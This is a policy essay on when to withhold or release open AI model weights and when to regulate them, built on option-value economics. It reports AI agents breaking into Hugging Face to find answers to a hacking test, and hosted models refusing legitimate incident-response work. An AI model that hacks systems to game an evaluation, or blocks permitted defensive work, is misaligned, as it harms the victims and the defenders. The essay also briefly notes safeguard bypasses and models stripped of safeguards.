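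A substitute may also reproduce a different share of the benefits than of the harm. Suppose a weaker open model already provides 80% of the benefits, because it is good enough for teachers and startups, but causes only 20% of the harm. After the wait, releasing the stronger model would add benefits of 18 and an expected harm of 48, so the developer should keep it hosted unless it learns that the model is safe. In this case, the fact that others have already published something nearly as good would be an argument against release. If the weaker model instead provided 20% of the benefits and caused 80% of the harm, even perfect information would be worth only 4.8, and there would be little reason to wait.

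Attackers who can use a substitute model through somebody else's servers may pay less than they would for a closed model. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models it compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Cost is a stronger barrier for those who want to run a large model privately, since they also need the hardware.

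Developers can also lower *r* by agreeing to wait, even if some don't join. If a developer has four rivals and each independently has a 20% chance of publishing an equivalent model during the wait, *r* is 59%, and the value of learning falls to 8.8, below the delay cost. If two of the four agree to hold back, *r* falls to 36% and the value of learning rises to 13.7, which is enough to make waiting worthwhile.

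Qi finds that firms can sustain such commitments voluntarily if the commitments are public and others can detect a breach. Everyone can see when a company publishes weights, but by then its rivals can only respond. Checking rivals' progress beforehand would help more, though Tan expects it to work better early in a race. A developer can wait if it knows its rivals are far behind, but it may rush if it learns that one is about to finish.

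Companies can affect one another's releases without any agreement. DeepSeek's release policy compares each model with the strongest existing open model, so each stronger open release raises the threshold below which DeepSeek can publish without further analysis. A developer that waits leaves that threshold unchanged.

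## Does withholding cause permanent losses that cancel the value of waiting?

In the running example, a developer that waits and then releases its model loses only the 10 of benefits from the waiting period and still gets the full 90 of later benefits. Many opponents of withholding think the real loss is larger, because delay permanently forfeits some benefits of open weights. If they are right, withholding is partly irreversible too, and the developer has to weigh the permanent losses from waiting against the permanent effects of release.

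### Permanent effects on both sides

With most environmental policies, both acting and waiting can cause permanent losses. A government that makes power stations install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from their smoke, cannot get the money back if acid rain turns out to be harmless. This is a reason to wait until the government knows more. But acid can also do permanent damage to lakes, which is a reason to act early. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, calls these two effects "sunk costs" and "sunk benefits". An ordinary cost-benefit analysis counts both amounts but leaves out their permanence. Leaving out the permanence of the costs makes the policy look too attractive, and leaving out the permanence of the damage makes it look not attractive enough.

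For model weights, the policy is to withhold them. This avoids the permanent harm of a dangerous release, and its sunk cost is any benefits lost during the wait that a later release cannot restore.

The two can be almost equal. In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) imagines a government that can spend $2 billion, either now or in ten years, to end emissions of 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, which will change after ten years to either $10 or $30 with equal probability. The pollutant decays at 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. Ending emissions now would avoid $2.5 billion of damage, so the ordinary cost-benefit rule favours acting now.

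Pindyck then compares acting now with waiting ten years. By waiting, the government keeps its money for a decade and then has only an even chance of needing to spend it. This benefit is worth $1.330 billion, while the extra pollution does expected damage of $1.243 billion, so waiting is better by $87 million. If the pollutant decays at 1% a year instead of 2%, the expected damage rises to $1.492 billion and the government should act at once.

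Pindyck also considers a government that can recover part of its $2 billion by reversing the policy later. With his original figures, acting now becomes the better choice if the government could recover more than about three-quarters of the money. A developer can easily reverse a decision to withhold weights by publishing them, but the dispute is about the losses that publication would not recover.

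*Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) explains which outcomes matter for each effect. A government regrets sunk costs if it later gets good news about the pollutant, and it regrets permanent damage if it gets bad news. Similarly, the developer will regret having waited if the model turns out to be safe, which has a 90% chance, and will regret having released it if it turns out to be dangerous. The developer is much more likely to regret waiting, but releasing a dangerous model involves a net loss of 510.

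### What climate economists found

Economists have studied the two effects together mostly in models of climate change. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a long time, but the equipment countries build to avoid emitting it is also long-lived.

Charles Kolstad showed in 1992 that if cutting emissions has no sunk cost, faster learning justifies lower initial emissions, as in Arrow and Fisher's result. As Pindyck recounts, Kolstad then made part of the cost sunk and found that faster learning could justify either lower or higher initial emissions. In a two-period model from 1996, he found that which of these held depended on how quickly the gas decays compared with how quickly the emission-cutting equipment wears out, and on the expected benefit of cutting emissions.

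Another of Kolstad's 1996 papers added learning to a standard model of the climate and the economy. Only the sunk cost of equipment mattered in that model, so the prospect of learning favoured smaller near-term emissions cuts. Temperatures rise slowly enough in the model that governments can always correct a mistake by cutting a little more later. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, notes that this economic effect is often the larger of the two in such research.

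Alistair and David Ulph took up the question in 1997. Drawing on this literature, Pindyck says that irreversibility affects today's decision if it would constrain what people want to do in some plausible future. The permanence of release therefore matters to a developer that might later want the weights back, and the permanence of withholding matters if the developer might later want users, research or protection that it can no longer get.

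The risk of catastrophe can change the result. Pindyck describes a 1994 model by Clarke and Reed in which a disaster might permanently reduce everyone's welfare to zero. If pollution has no effect on the chance of disaster, people should pollute more now, because the disaster may come whatever they do. If pollution raises the chance steeply, they should pollute less. If it raises the chance only slightly, either could be right. For weights, the result similarly depends on how much withholding one model lowers the chance of a disaster, which depends on whether attackers can get a substitute.

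Pindyck concluded that research had not settled whether governments should act quickly on climate change. Studies that left out catastrophes gave some support to moving slowly. Studies that included them supported stricter policies, but largely assumed the catastrophes rather than inferring them from evidence. The debate over releasing weights has the same weakness, since the harm of 600 in the running example is an assumption.

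### When better evidence favours acting early

Larry Epstein worked out a general test in 1980 for how the prospect of better evidence should affect an early decision. Imagine the developer at the end of the wait, when it believes that the chance of danger is *p*. How much better off would it be if it had already released the model? Epstein's test depends on how this gain varies with *p*:

- If the curve is concave, meaning that it bends downwards, better evidence favours less early release.
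- If it is convex, meaning that it bends upwards, better evidence favours more early release.
- If it is neither, the test gives no general answer.

| | Gain from having released already | Shape | Better evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only release is permanent | The smaller of 0 and 90 − 600*p* | Concave | Waiting |
| Only withholding is permanent | The larger of 0 and 90 − 600*p* | Convex | Releasing |
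| Both are permanent | 90 − 600*p* | Straight line | Neither |

The top row is the running example. When *p* is below 15%, the developer would release at the end of the wait anyway, so releasing earlier gains it nothing more. When *p* is above 15%, it would regret having released. The middle row would apply to a model that the developer could release only today but could recall at any time.

In real choices, both options are often partly reversible. If a developer could recall its weights at some cost, and waiting meant losing some later benefits, the curve would be flat, then fall, then flatten again. Ulph and Ulph found that even a simple model of global warming does not meet Epstein's conditions, so economists cannot assume that the prospect of learning justifies lower emissions today.

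Weights are a simpler case because nobody can recall them. If waiting permanently loses a share *L* of the later benefits, the gain from having released becomes the smaller of 90*L* and 90 − 600*p*. This is still concave, so better evidence about the danger still favours waiting. But the developer now has to weigh the value of that evidence against 90*L*, and a large enough loss will outweigh it.

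### A test for permanence

If releasing the weights a year late leaves things as they would have been after an on-time release, the loss is a delay cost, which the 10 in the example already includes. A teacher who gets a model in 2027 instead of 2026, for instance, might miss a year of using it but be no worse off in 2028. If the teacher is still worse off in 2028, the remaining shortfall is a permanent loss, and the later benefits are less than 90.

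Many losses are partly permanent. Suppose a late model starts with 40% fewer benefits than it would otherwise have had, and the gap closes steadily over two years. If the 90 in benefits would have arrived evenly over five years, the shortfall averages 20% over the first two years, which is 8% of the five-year total.

The benefits in the example are only those that open release adds to hosted access, so a loss that hosted access would prevent does not count. If the question is what is best for society, a loss to the developer that is simply a gain to a rival does not count either.

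### Developers who build on another supplier's model

A software firm that needs an open model this year will use one that is available. By the time a withheld model is released, the firm may have built its products around a rival's model.

*Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) uses Hugging Face data to study how AI companies decide how open to make their models and how other firms decide which models to build on. Jamison and Yu estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They infer that companies release open models largely to improve later ones. Outside developers fine-tune a model and build applications with it, the company learns from their work, and its next model attracts more of them. A company that withheld one model's weights would have a weaker next model and fewer users, and releasing the old weights late might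 not make up for that.

However, Jamison and Yu inferred the long-run benefit rather than measuring it directly. They set the costs of openness to match what companies had done, assumed the companies had chosen sensibly, and attributed the rest of the motive to future gains. They call some of their estimates preliminary. They observe that new generations of models replace old ones quickly, which gives a late supplier repeated chances to win developers back.

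The company would bear most of the loss. A firm that builds on Z.ai's model still has a model, and Z.ai, rather than the company, learns from the firm's work. Society loses if Z.ai's model is worse or less safe, or if switching back is expensive. A government might also count the loss of a domestic supplier. These are reasons to expect some permanent loss, but probably a much smaller one than the company would report.

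### Safety research that comes too late

AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt weighs the research benefits of open models against deaths from biological weapons in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025). For models that could significantly help amateurs make such weapons, he estimates that publishing the weights would kill about 100,000 more people a year on average than if only well-guarded hosted models had this ability.

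Most of these expected deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which Greenblatt says killed around 30 million people. He puts the added chance at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. A 0.1% chance would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so a total of 100,000 requires a chance of about 0.33% or some much deadlier pandemics. He calls the estimate very uncertain. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the damage is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and he doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large.

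Greenblatt still thinks release would probably do more good than harm, because it could lower the risk of an AI takeover, in which humans lose control to AI systems. With open weights, researchers outside the AI companies can retrain a model, use a version that never refuses and examine its internal workings. The public can also learn from open models what AI can do. He puts the chance of takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity.

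Twenty per cent of humanity is about 1.6 billion people, so open release would save more than 100,000 lives if it reduced that expected toll by more than one part in 16,000. Because this threshold is so small, the argument looks easy to satisfy but is also fragile. Greenblatt accepts that open models may help outsiders make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably bad. If this raised the expected toll by one part in 16,000, it would cancel a benefit of the same size, and nobody can measure effects that small. He describes release as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain, and does not campaign for it. He also advises people who worry mainly about takeover not to campaign against it.

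Greenblatt compares release with no release, whereas a developer that waits is comparing release now with release later. Starting research a year late mostly just delays its benefits if the results are still useful when they arrive. The loss becomes permanent if much more powerful systems arrive first, and those are the systems he worries about. The claim that withholding permanently harms safety research is therefore strongest for people who expect such systems soon.

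The best reply is that researchers need access to the model, and a developer can give them that without releasing it to everyone, by letting them retrain a hosted copy and inspect its workings. Greenblatt himself says that better access for safety researchers would make the benefits of open weights "substantially lower". Researchers can also study existing open models, although these may lack whatever is new in the withheld one.

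Waiting could also reduce deaths from an eventual release. Greenblatt thinks that better screening of synthetic DNA orders, with strict checks on customers, could remove most of the risk from models at this level. If governments introduced it during the wait, the same release would be less dangerous. But he expects open weights to become harmful overall once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by perhaps half, or can copy themselves and adapt without human help. If a developer waits while its rivals reach that point, the research it hoped to support may become less relevant.

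### Defenders whose tools refuse to help

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gave supporters of open weights their best example. OpenAI's agents broke into the company's systems between 9 and 13 July while looking for answers to a test of hacking ability. At the time, Hugging Face knew only that an autonomous AI system was attacking it.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff reconstructing the attack had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, and began by sending them to leading models through commercial APIs. The records contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked the requests. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused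 a large part of that work".

Hugging Face switched to Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines. The model helped staff work out the order of events, find which passwords and keys the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face said this took hours instead of the usual days. Because the company ran the model itself, it also didn't have to send stolen credentials or the attacker's data to anyone else.

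After the breach, Hugging Face's Clem Delangue said that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026). David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's chief adviser on AI, argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones would do. Nvidia, whose chips run many of these models, announced an alliance to give defenders open tools. *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (Help Net Security, 2026) also quotes a reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who agreed that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. But he thought that where attackers have a strong advantage, open access was at least as likely to help them as to help defenders.

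This incident shows that safeguards on hosted models can stop a legitimate defender during an emergency, and that an open model several months behind the frontier can be good enough for the job. A single incident cannot show how often this happens, or whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall. The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent* reports that several security researchers had already complained about Anthropic's safeguards, so the problem is probably wider than one company, although the complaints do not establish how widespread it is.

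The incident is also weak evidence about how much harm withholding another model would do, because Hugging Face needed an open model and already had one. It had detected the attack and begun to contain it before OpenAI made contact, so Help Net Security exaggerates in calling effective defence "impossible" without the switch. Hugging Face added that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

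Providers can fix some of these refusals without publishing any weights. OpenAI's trusted access programme gives approved defenders fuller use of its models, but Hugging Face was brought in only after the attack (OpenAI, 2026). A defender would need to join such a programme before an attack. Even then, it would have to send sensitive data to an outside company, which could still turn it away. A model that people can run themselves avoids these problems.

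Most of this loss lasts only as long as the delay. A security team that gets an open model a year late is about as well equipped from then on as it would have been without the wait. The exception is lasting damage from attacks during that year, if the team could have prevented it with the withheld model but not with hosted access or an older open model.

### Control in the hands of a few companies

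If only a few companies control the best models, those companies and their governments can decide who uses them. Forlini describes how, in June 2026, the American government used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards. If the weights had been published, existing copies would have kept working.

The government later lifted the restrictions and Anthropic restored access, according to ETV Bharat's *Hugging Face Confirms AI Agent-Driven Data Breach, Sparking Cyber Guardrails Debate* (2026). By the test above, this was a temporary loss. A loss would be permanent only if some effect of withholding lasted after release, such as laws written to suit the leading companies or a market in which new firms can no longer compete.

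Commey allows for this with a one-time loss from controlled access, which can represent political capture, a security breach at the provider or a widespread service failure. Controlled access was the best policy in 25.8% of the combinations with the smallest assumed losses and 12.7% of those with the largest. Such a loss could matter a great deal, but Commey assumed its size rather than estimating it.

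One developer's pause is unlikely to concentrate control much while others keep publishing strong open models. Companies also owe their position to chips, data and money, which published weights do not provide. Openness may even help a leading company stay ahead. Jamison and Yu interpret open releases partly as competition for future control of the developers and products that gather around a model.

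Permanent loss is a much stronger concern if every leading developer withholds its models for years. Their combined delay could then cause a loss that no single company's delay would. A government that sets a rule for the whole industry should therefore assume a larger permanent loss than one developer should when deciding about one model.

### Harm that an open model would have prevented

Some losses from withholding a model are permanent. If a hospital patient dies during a cyberattack that an open model would have helped to stop, releasing the model later does not help the patient. Anyone who treats deaths from a dangerous release as irreversible has to treat this death as irreversible too.

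The analyst should still count each such death only once. If the 10 lost during the waiting period already includes these deaths, adding them again as a permanent loss would double-count them. If the 10 covers only lost convenience and income, the analyst has to add the deaths separately.

The estimate also has to subtract the harm that the same model would have caused. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. The platform needed an unrestricted model for its own defence, but it was also distributing such models to anyone who wanted one. The count does not measure how many people used them in attacks.

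Neither side can easily identify the people its policy would have saved. A developer could get better evidence by asking incident responders to record when hosted models refused them, what they used instead, and whether an open copy of the withheld model would have changed the outcome. For now, the Hugging Face case is good evidence that a refusal happened, but not that it led to serious harm.

### How large a loss would cancel the advantage

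With 50% detection and a 5% false-alarm rate, waiting was worth 51.45. That figure includes expected later benefits of 81.45, which is 90 times the 90.5% chance of release. If waiting permanently loses a share *L* of those benefits, its value is

51.45 − 81.45L.

Releasing now is worth 40, so waiting is worth the same when *L* is about 14%. A loss of 5% reduces the advantage of waiting from 11.45 to about 7.4. A loss of 20% makes releasing now the better choice.

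The case for waiting is more sensitive to permanent losses if a substitute might appear. With a 30% chance that one appears at the end of the wait, waiting is worth about 45.0 − 84.0*L*, and a loss of about 6% cancels its advantage. This assumes the substitute arrives too late to prevent the permanent loss. If it fully restored the lost benefits, the threshold would be nearly 9%.

| What the developer learns by waiting | Loss that cancels the advantage | With a 30% chance of a substitute |
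|---|---|---|
| The truth, for certain | 51% | 31% |
| 50% detection, 5% false alarms | 14% | 6% |
| 40% detection, 5% false alarms | 8% | 2% |
| 30% detection, 5% false alarms | 2% | No loss needed: release now |

With the gradual loss of 8% from the earlier calculation, a developer with 50% detection would therefore do better to wait if it had no rivals, but not if it faced a 30% chance of a substitute. With perfect evidence, it would do better to wait in both cases. People who agree about the size of a permanent loss can still disagree about waiting if they expect to learn different amounts.

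Harm such as a patient's death is slightly different because it happens whether or not the developer eventually releases the model. With 50% detection and no substitute, a fixed loss of 11.45 would cancel the advantage of waiting.

The size of a permanent loss can also depend on the length of the wait. Suppose the loss builds up steadily and reaches 14% by the end of the full waiting period. Waiting only for the quick test, which takes a fifth of the time, would lose about 2.8% of later benefits, or 2.3. The quick test's advantage over immediate release would fall from 14.35 to about 12, while the advantage of a full period of monitoring would disappear. But some losses happen all at once, for example when a large customer signs a long contract. A short wait avoids that loss only if it ends before the contract is signed.

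### Learning about the loss while waiting

Now suppose the developer doesn't know in advance how much it will permanently lose. The loss will be either 28% or nothing, with equal chances. The average loss is 14%, so a developer that commits to the full wait gains almost nothing over releasing now.

The developer can do better if it gets a warning. Suppose that a fifth of the way through the waiting period, before any permanent loss has occurred, it learns whether one is coming. If so, it releases at once and gets 38, which is 40 minus the 2 already lost to delay. If not, it keeps monitoring and gets 51.45. The average is about 44.7, so starting to wait is clearly better than releasing immediately. If the developer learned of the loss only after it had happened, the average would stay at about 40.

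A developer can detect some of the claimed losses before they become permanent. It can watch which models software firms are adopting and ask when they expect to commit to one. It can ask safety researchers what they cannot do with hosted access, then fix the problem or release the weights before the work loses its value. Concentration is harder to track because the companies that benefit may help to write the rules. The first clear evidence of harm that an open model would have prevented may be the harm itself, so the developer has to allow for that loss before it decides to wait.

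## Does the same argument favour delaying restrictions on open models?

Some opponents of AI legislation argue that lawmakers should wait for evidence before they act, using the same theory that favours waiting before a release.

In *The Value of Waiting*, an essay published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) responds to the common complaint that governments cannot keep up with AI. He argues that regulators, like firms deciding when to invest, hold a real option because they can pass a rule now or wait until they know what needs regulating. He counts this flexibility as part of a new rule's total value. But passing the rule uses up some of that flexibility, so an analyst should subtract the value lost, just as Arrow and Fisher subtracted quasi-option value from the benefits of development.

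Rinehart argues that problems will become clearer with time and that existing law can deal with harm in the meantime. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI, and also points to consumer protection, product recalls and the courts. His argument also depends on an unstated premise, that a bad law is hard to reverse. If Congress could easily correct its mistakes, it would have little reason to wait before legislating.

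He also admits that waiting leaves companies unsure which rules they will face, which is why they often ask for clear rules early. He thinks badly written state laws would be worse than this uncertainty.

Rinehart's essay is about AI bills in general, and his point about existing law is much weaker for open weights. A regulator can make a carmaker recall a faulty car, but a developer cannot recall weights that other people have copied. Rinehart also writes that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks. That could be right for a hosted model, but detection may come too late for a model with open weights.

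### What the United States decided in 2024, and what followed

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, applied similar reasoning to open weights in July 2024. It advised the government to develop ways of monitoring the risks but not to restrict open weights immediately (NTIA, 2024). It had also considered restricting weights or simply accepting and promoting openness.

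NTIA's *Recommendations* explain that there was not enough evidence about marginal risk to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. A ban would also have made that evidence harder to gather. NTIA wanted officials to choose indicators for each risk, set a threshold for each indicator, and prepare possible responses. Closed models would provide early warning, because open models tend to reach the same capabilities later. NTIA called this lag the "policymaking runway". It warned that restrictions work best before a capability appears in any open model, since the capability may be impossible to remove afterwards. It also acknowledged that the government could not yet monitor or respond to many of the risks.

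NTIA's argument for delay was sound because it came with a plan for learning and acting. Its advice is no longer current. President Trump revoked the Biden administration's AI order, under which NTIA had reported, on his first day back in office, according to the law firm Lewis Brisbois (2026). The government also abandoned a proposed rule that would have made developers of the most advanced models report their safety tests and how they protected their weights. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, estimate that the rule would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months.

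The new administration went further than NTIA in supporting open models. Its July 2025 action plan said such models had "geostrategic value", according to FedScoop (2025). On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary programme for the government to examine advanced models before release. Tech Policy Press reported that the final order allowed up to 30 days of early access, down from 90 in a draft. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order expressly rules out using it to create mandatory licensing.

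In August the White House told AI companies that the US testing programme would not cover open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. If he is right, that is as much a reason to give an agency powers it can adjust as to have no rules.

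The government was much stricter with hosted models. Khawam explains that the June export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 required a licence to give any foreign person access. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that OpenAI then agreed to let the government approve each customer for GPT-5.6. Some customers turned to open models because nobody could withdraw them. Between January and June, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to different models, fell from 55% to 33%. The restrictions cannot explain the whole fall, because most of that period came before them.

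Officials considered restricting open models. In July the White House reportedly favoured bans on particular Chinese models over a blanket ban (The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*), but by mid-November it had not restricted them. The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September is voluntary (Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?*, 2026).

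The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* quotes a White House official reaffirming "strong support" for open weights on 24 November. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had urged the government to avoid "premature restrictions". Anthropic's Dario Amodei disagreed with parts of Huang's letter, arguing that sufficiently capable open models could help people make biological weapons from publicly available information. Both men have a commercial interest, because open models increase demand for Nvidia's chips and Anthropic sells hosted access to its models.

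The United States has therefore followed NTIA's advice not to restrict open weights, but has done much less of the monitoring that was supposed to accompany it. It still learns something from CAISI's tests of open models such as Kimi K3, and early access to closed models can show what open ones may soon be able to do. But unless a developer volunteers its own results, officials may not learn what an open model can do until its weights are public.

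### Preparing to regulate later

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare to regulate well, an approach they call "radical optionality". They assume that AI as important as the industrial revolution might arrive within ten years, that its capabilities and risks are deeply uncertain, and that its military uses mean it will eventually need some oversight. They also assume that governments need years to build the capacity to provide that oversight.

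Their proposals include mandatory reports to government, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, better security for weights, and more staff and money for government testing. They also want agencies, rather than legislators, to define which models a law covers, because agencies can update definitions faster. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, DeepSeek released R1, and the final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. NTIA had noticed a similar problem with counting parameters. Meta's Llama 3 8B was too small to meet the government's definition of a potentially dangerous model, but it beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks.

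Some laws that block regulation also close off options. In 2025 Congress considered barring states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills passed by Congress became law in 2023. Congress would therefore have been unlikely to reverse the ban or pass substantial federal laws in place of the state ones. Rinehart's advice to wait before making a commitment that is hard to reverse also applies to such a ban.

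Winter and Bullock accept that officials with new powers might use them too soon, and they rely on elected politicians to restrain those officials. They leave out broader emergency powers because governments can abuse them. They say preparation would be worth almost any amount of money, even if a given measure had a 95% chance of achieving nothing, but that conclusion depends on how much they assume is at stake. Legislators also have limited time and political support, so they have to choose which measures to pursue first.

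The plan has a gap for open weights, because developers can keep publishing them while the government prepares. Winter and Bullock want weights secured against theft by foreign powers, but anyone, including those powers, can copy published weights. Mandatory reports therefore preserve the option to restrict a model only if they arrive before its release and somebody has the authority to block that release.

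### How likely must danger be to justify a ban?

Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, consider how to judge AI rules whose costs and benefits are too uncertain for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Their Harvard Kennedy School paper discusses three methods that bear on open weights:

- **Break-even analysis** finds how large a risk would have to be for a rule to be worthwhile, much as the crop studies solved for the tolerable harm.
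- **Real-options analysis** treats a rule as an investment that a government can delay, expand, revise or abandon.
- **The precautionary principle** favours caution when the possible harm is severe.

Gibson and Tang think caution about AI is reasonable because the harm might be nearly existential. They also want governments to monitor what happens and reconsider their decisions when new evidence arrives. So they support neither waiting by default nor passing a law and never reviewing it.

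The running example can combine these methods. Suppose the developer would publish immediately unless the government banned publication during the waiting period. The government plans to lift the ban if the evidence is reassuring, but there is a chance *k* that politics keeps it in place anyway. Nobody would then get the later benefits. With 50% detection and a 5% false-alarm rate, an informed wait is worth 51.45, so the ban is worth

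(1 − k) × 51.45.

Without a ban, the release is worth 40, so the ban is better only if *k* is below about 22%. If waiting reveals the truth for certain, the limit rises to about 51%.

The next table turns this round and shows how likely danger must be to justify the ban.

| Chance that the ban outlasts its purpose | Smallest chance of danger that justifies it, with perfect evidence | With 50% detection and 5% false alarms |
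|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 5.6% |
| 25% | 6.1% | 10.4% |
| 50% | 9.9% | 13.3% |
| 100% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

Rinehart's concern about lasting mistakes is therefore a good reason to demand stronger evidence before banning publication. It is also a reason to give the ban an expiry date, so that it ends even if Congress is deadlocked. But a deadlocked Congress could let the ban lapse after evidence of real danger emerges.

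Precaution matters here because nobody knows how large the harm would be. If a dangerous release did harm of 6,000 instead of 600, a chance of danger above 1.7% would justify even a permanent ban. Some scholars go further and treat extinction as an infinite loss, which would outweigh any finite benefit even at a tiny probability. Winter and Bullock reply that restrictions in democracies might not lower the overall chance of catastrophe, because authoritarian states would continue their research. Powerful AI might also prevent a different catastrophe, such as a pandemic.

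### Repealing a law and recalling a model

Congress can repeal a law, and a court can strike it down. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, notes that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, so an American licensing scheme could well be challenged in court.

Some effects of a law outlast it, though. A startup that closed because of a ban does not reopen when Congress lifts it, and investors may have moved their money elsewhere. Winter and Bullock argue that regulatory barriers to nuclear power probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution, which more nuclear plants could have prevented. A fair comparison therefore has to include the permanent losses from regulation as well as the chance that a bad law survives.

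Publishing a model's weights is permanent. A government that delays legislation can still restrict later models, but not those that developers publish in the meantime. Suppose they publish five models with new capabilities during a year's delay, and each has an independent 10% chance of being dangerous. There is then a 41% chance that at least one dangerous model is public by the end of the year. A law passed at that point could stop a sixth model, but it would not remove the first five. If one of those already had the sixth model's dangerous capability, the law would prevent little harm.

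Governments can still influence how people use models that are already public. Two Republican committee chairs in the House want to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open models. The administration has considered making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to the Hindustan Times article *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Such rules could reduce American dependence on Chinese suppliers, but an attacker with a downloaded copy would ignore them.

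Controls on chips can have more effect on attackers, because large models need powerful hardware. In November the Commerce Department tightened rules meant to stop countries from evading chip controls by renting computers abroad (CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*). It can relax or extend these rules later, even if the weights have already been released. But chip controls do little about models small enough to run on ordinary machines.

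The strongest argument for delaying restrictions is that comparable weights are already public or that foreign developers will soon publish them. NTIA said that restrictions would depend heavily on international agreement, and Chinese companies now make most of the leading open models. With a 50% chance of detection, the earlier limit of about 53% on the chance of a rival release also applies to a ban, even if the government is certain to lift it on time. Above that limit, a ban would mostly deprive people of American open models while attackers used Chinese ones.

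The case for early limits is strongest when a dangerous new capability exists only in closed models. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that if society can learn about a technology's risks over time, it should adopt the technology gradually at first and then faster. Gans objects that some harms appear only in use, but this objection has less force here because a limit on publishing weights would still allow hosted use.

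Option value thus favours whichever step keeps the more valuable choices open, which is sometimes passing a law. A short ban on the first open model with a dangerous new capability can preserve more than inaction, because the government can lift the ban later but nobody can withdraw the model once it is released. A ban on a model whose equivalent is already public gives up benefits while keeping almost no valuable choices open.

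A government that waits for a clear warning may not have time to act on it. Suppose a closed model shows a dangerous capability in January and an open model matches it in July, a gap within the range that AISI measured for cyber capabilities. If Congress starts work in January and takes a year to pass a law, the law comes six months too late. An agency that already had the power to pause a release and needed two months to use it could act in March.

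## What would a rule for waiting have to specify?

An agency that can pause a release, or a developer that pauses its own, still has to decide what would end the pause. If it leaves this until the evidence arrives, people who always wanted to release the model can call the evidence reassuring, and people who always opposed release can ask for more. A rule for waiting therefore has to name five things in advance:

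- the uncertain question
- the evidence that would answer it
- the findings that would lead to release, and those that would lead to refusal
- the date on which the developer will decide
- the events that would reopen the decision before then

### Why each part matters

A rule for waiting has to specify a question that a test could answer. A developer who asks only whether the model is safe could wait forever. A test could establish, for example, whether a novice can do more laboratory work with the model, without its safeguards, than with the best open model. With that question, the developer would know what evidence to collect. Logs from a filtered service would not be enough, because the question concerns the unfiltered model.

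Waiting has quasi-option value only if some findings could lead to release and others could lead to refusal. Otherwise the hold is either a refusal or a delayed release, because the evidence cannot change the decision.

The developer also has to decide, before seeing any results, which findings will count as an alarm. In the earlier monitoring example, the threshold was six serious attempts at misuse in six months. If managers keen to release raised it to ten, monitoring would catch 54% of dangerous models instead of 93%, and QOV would fall from about 46 to about 28.

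A rule for waiting needs a review date, because without one a hold can continue long after it has stopped producing evidence. With 50% detection and a 5% false-alarm rate, waiting was better than immediate release by 11.45. If the developer waited six months and then delayed the decision further without learning anything more, it would lose about 1.5 a month on average, erasing that advantage in less than another eight months. The rule must also specify what happens if the evidence is still limited on the review date. In the running example, the developer should release the weights if it estimates the chance of danger at below 15%, and otherwise keep the model hosted.

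Some events make the rest of a wait pointless. If a rival published an equivalent model two months into a six-month wait, waiting the remaining four months would lose about 6.7 in benefits, and the findings could no longer prevent the harm.

### A worked rule for a model with biological capability

Suppose a developer has finished a model that answers biology questions as well as an expert. The developer starts with the figures in the running example, including the 10% chance of danger. Every number in the table is illustrative.

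| Part of the rule | Illustrative terms |
|---|---|
| Question | Without its safeguards, would the model at least double a novice's odds of completing laboratory tasks related to making a virus, compared with the best open model? |
| Hosted access | Six months from 1 March, with filters on and logs kept |
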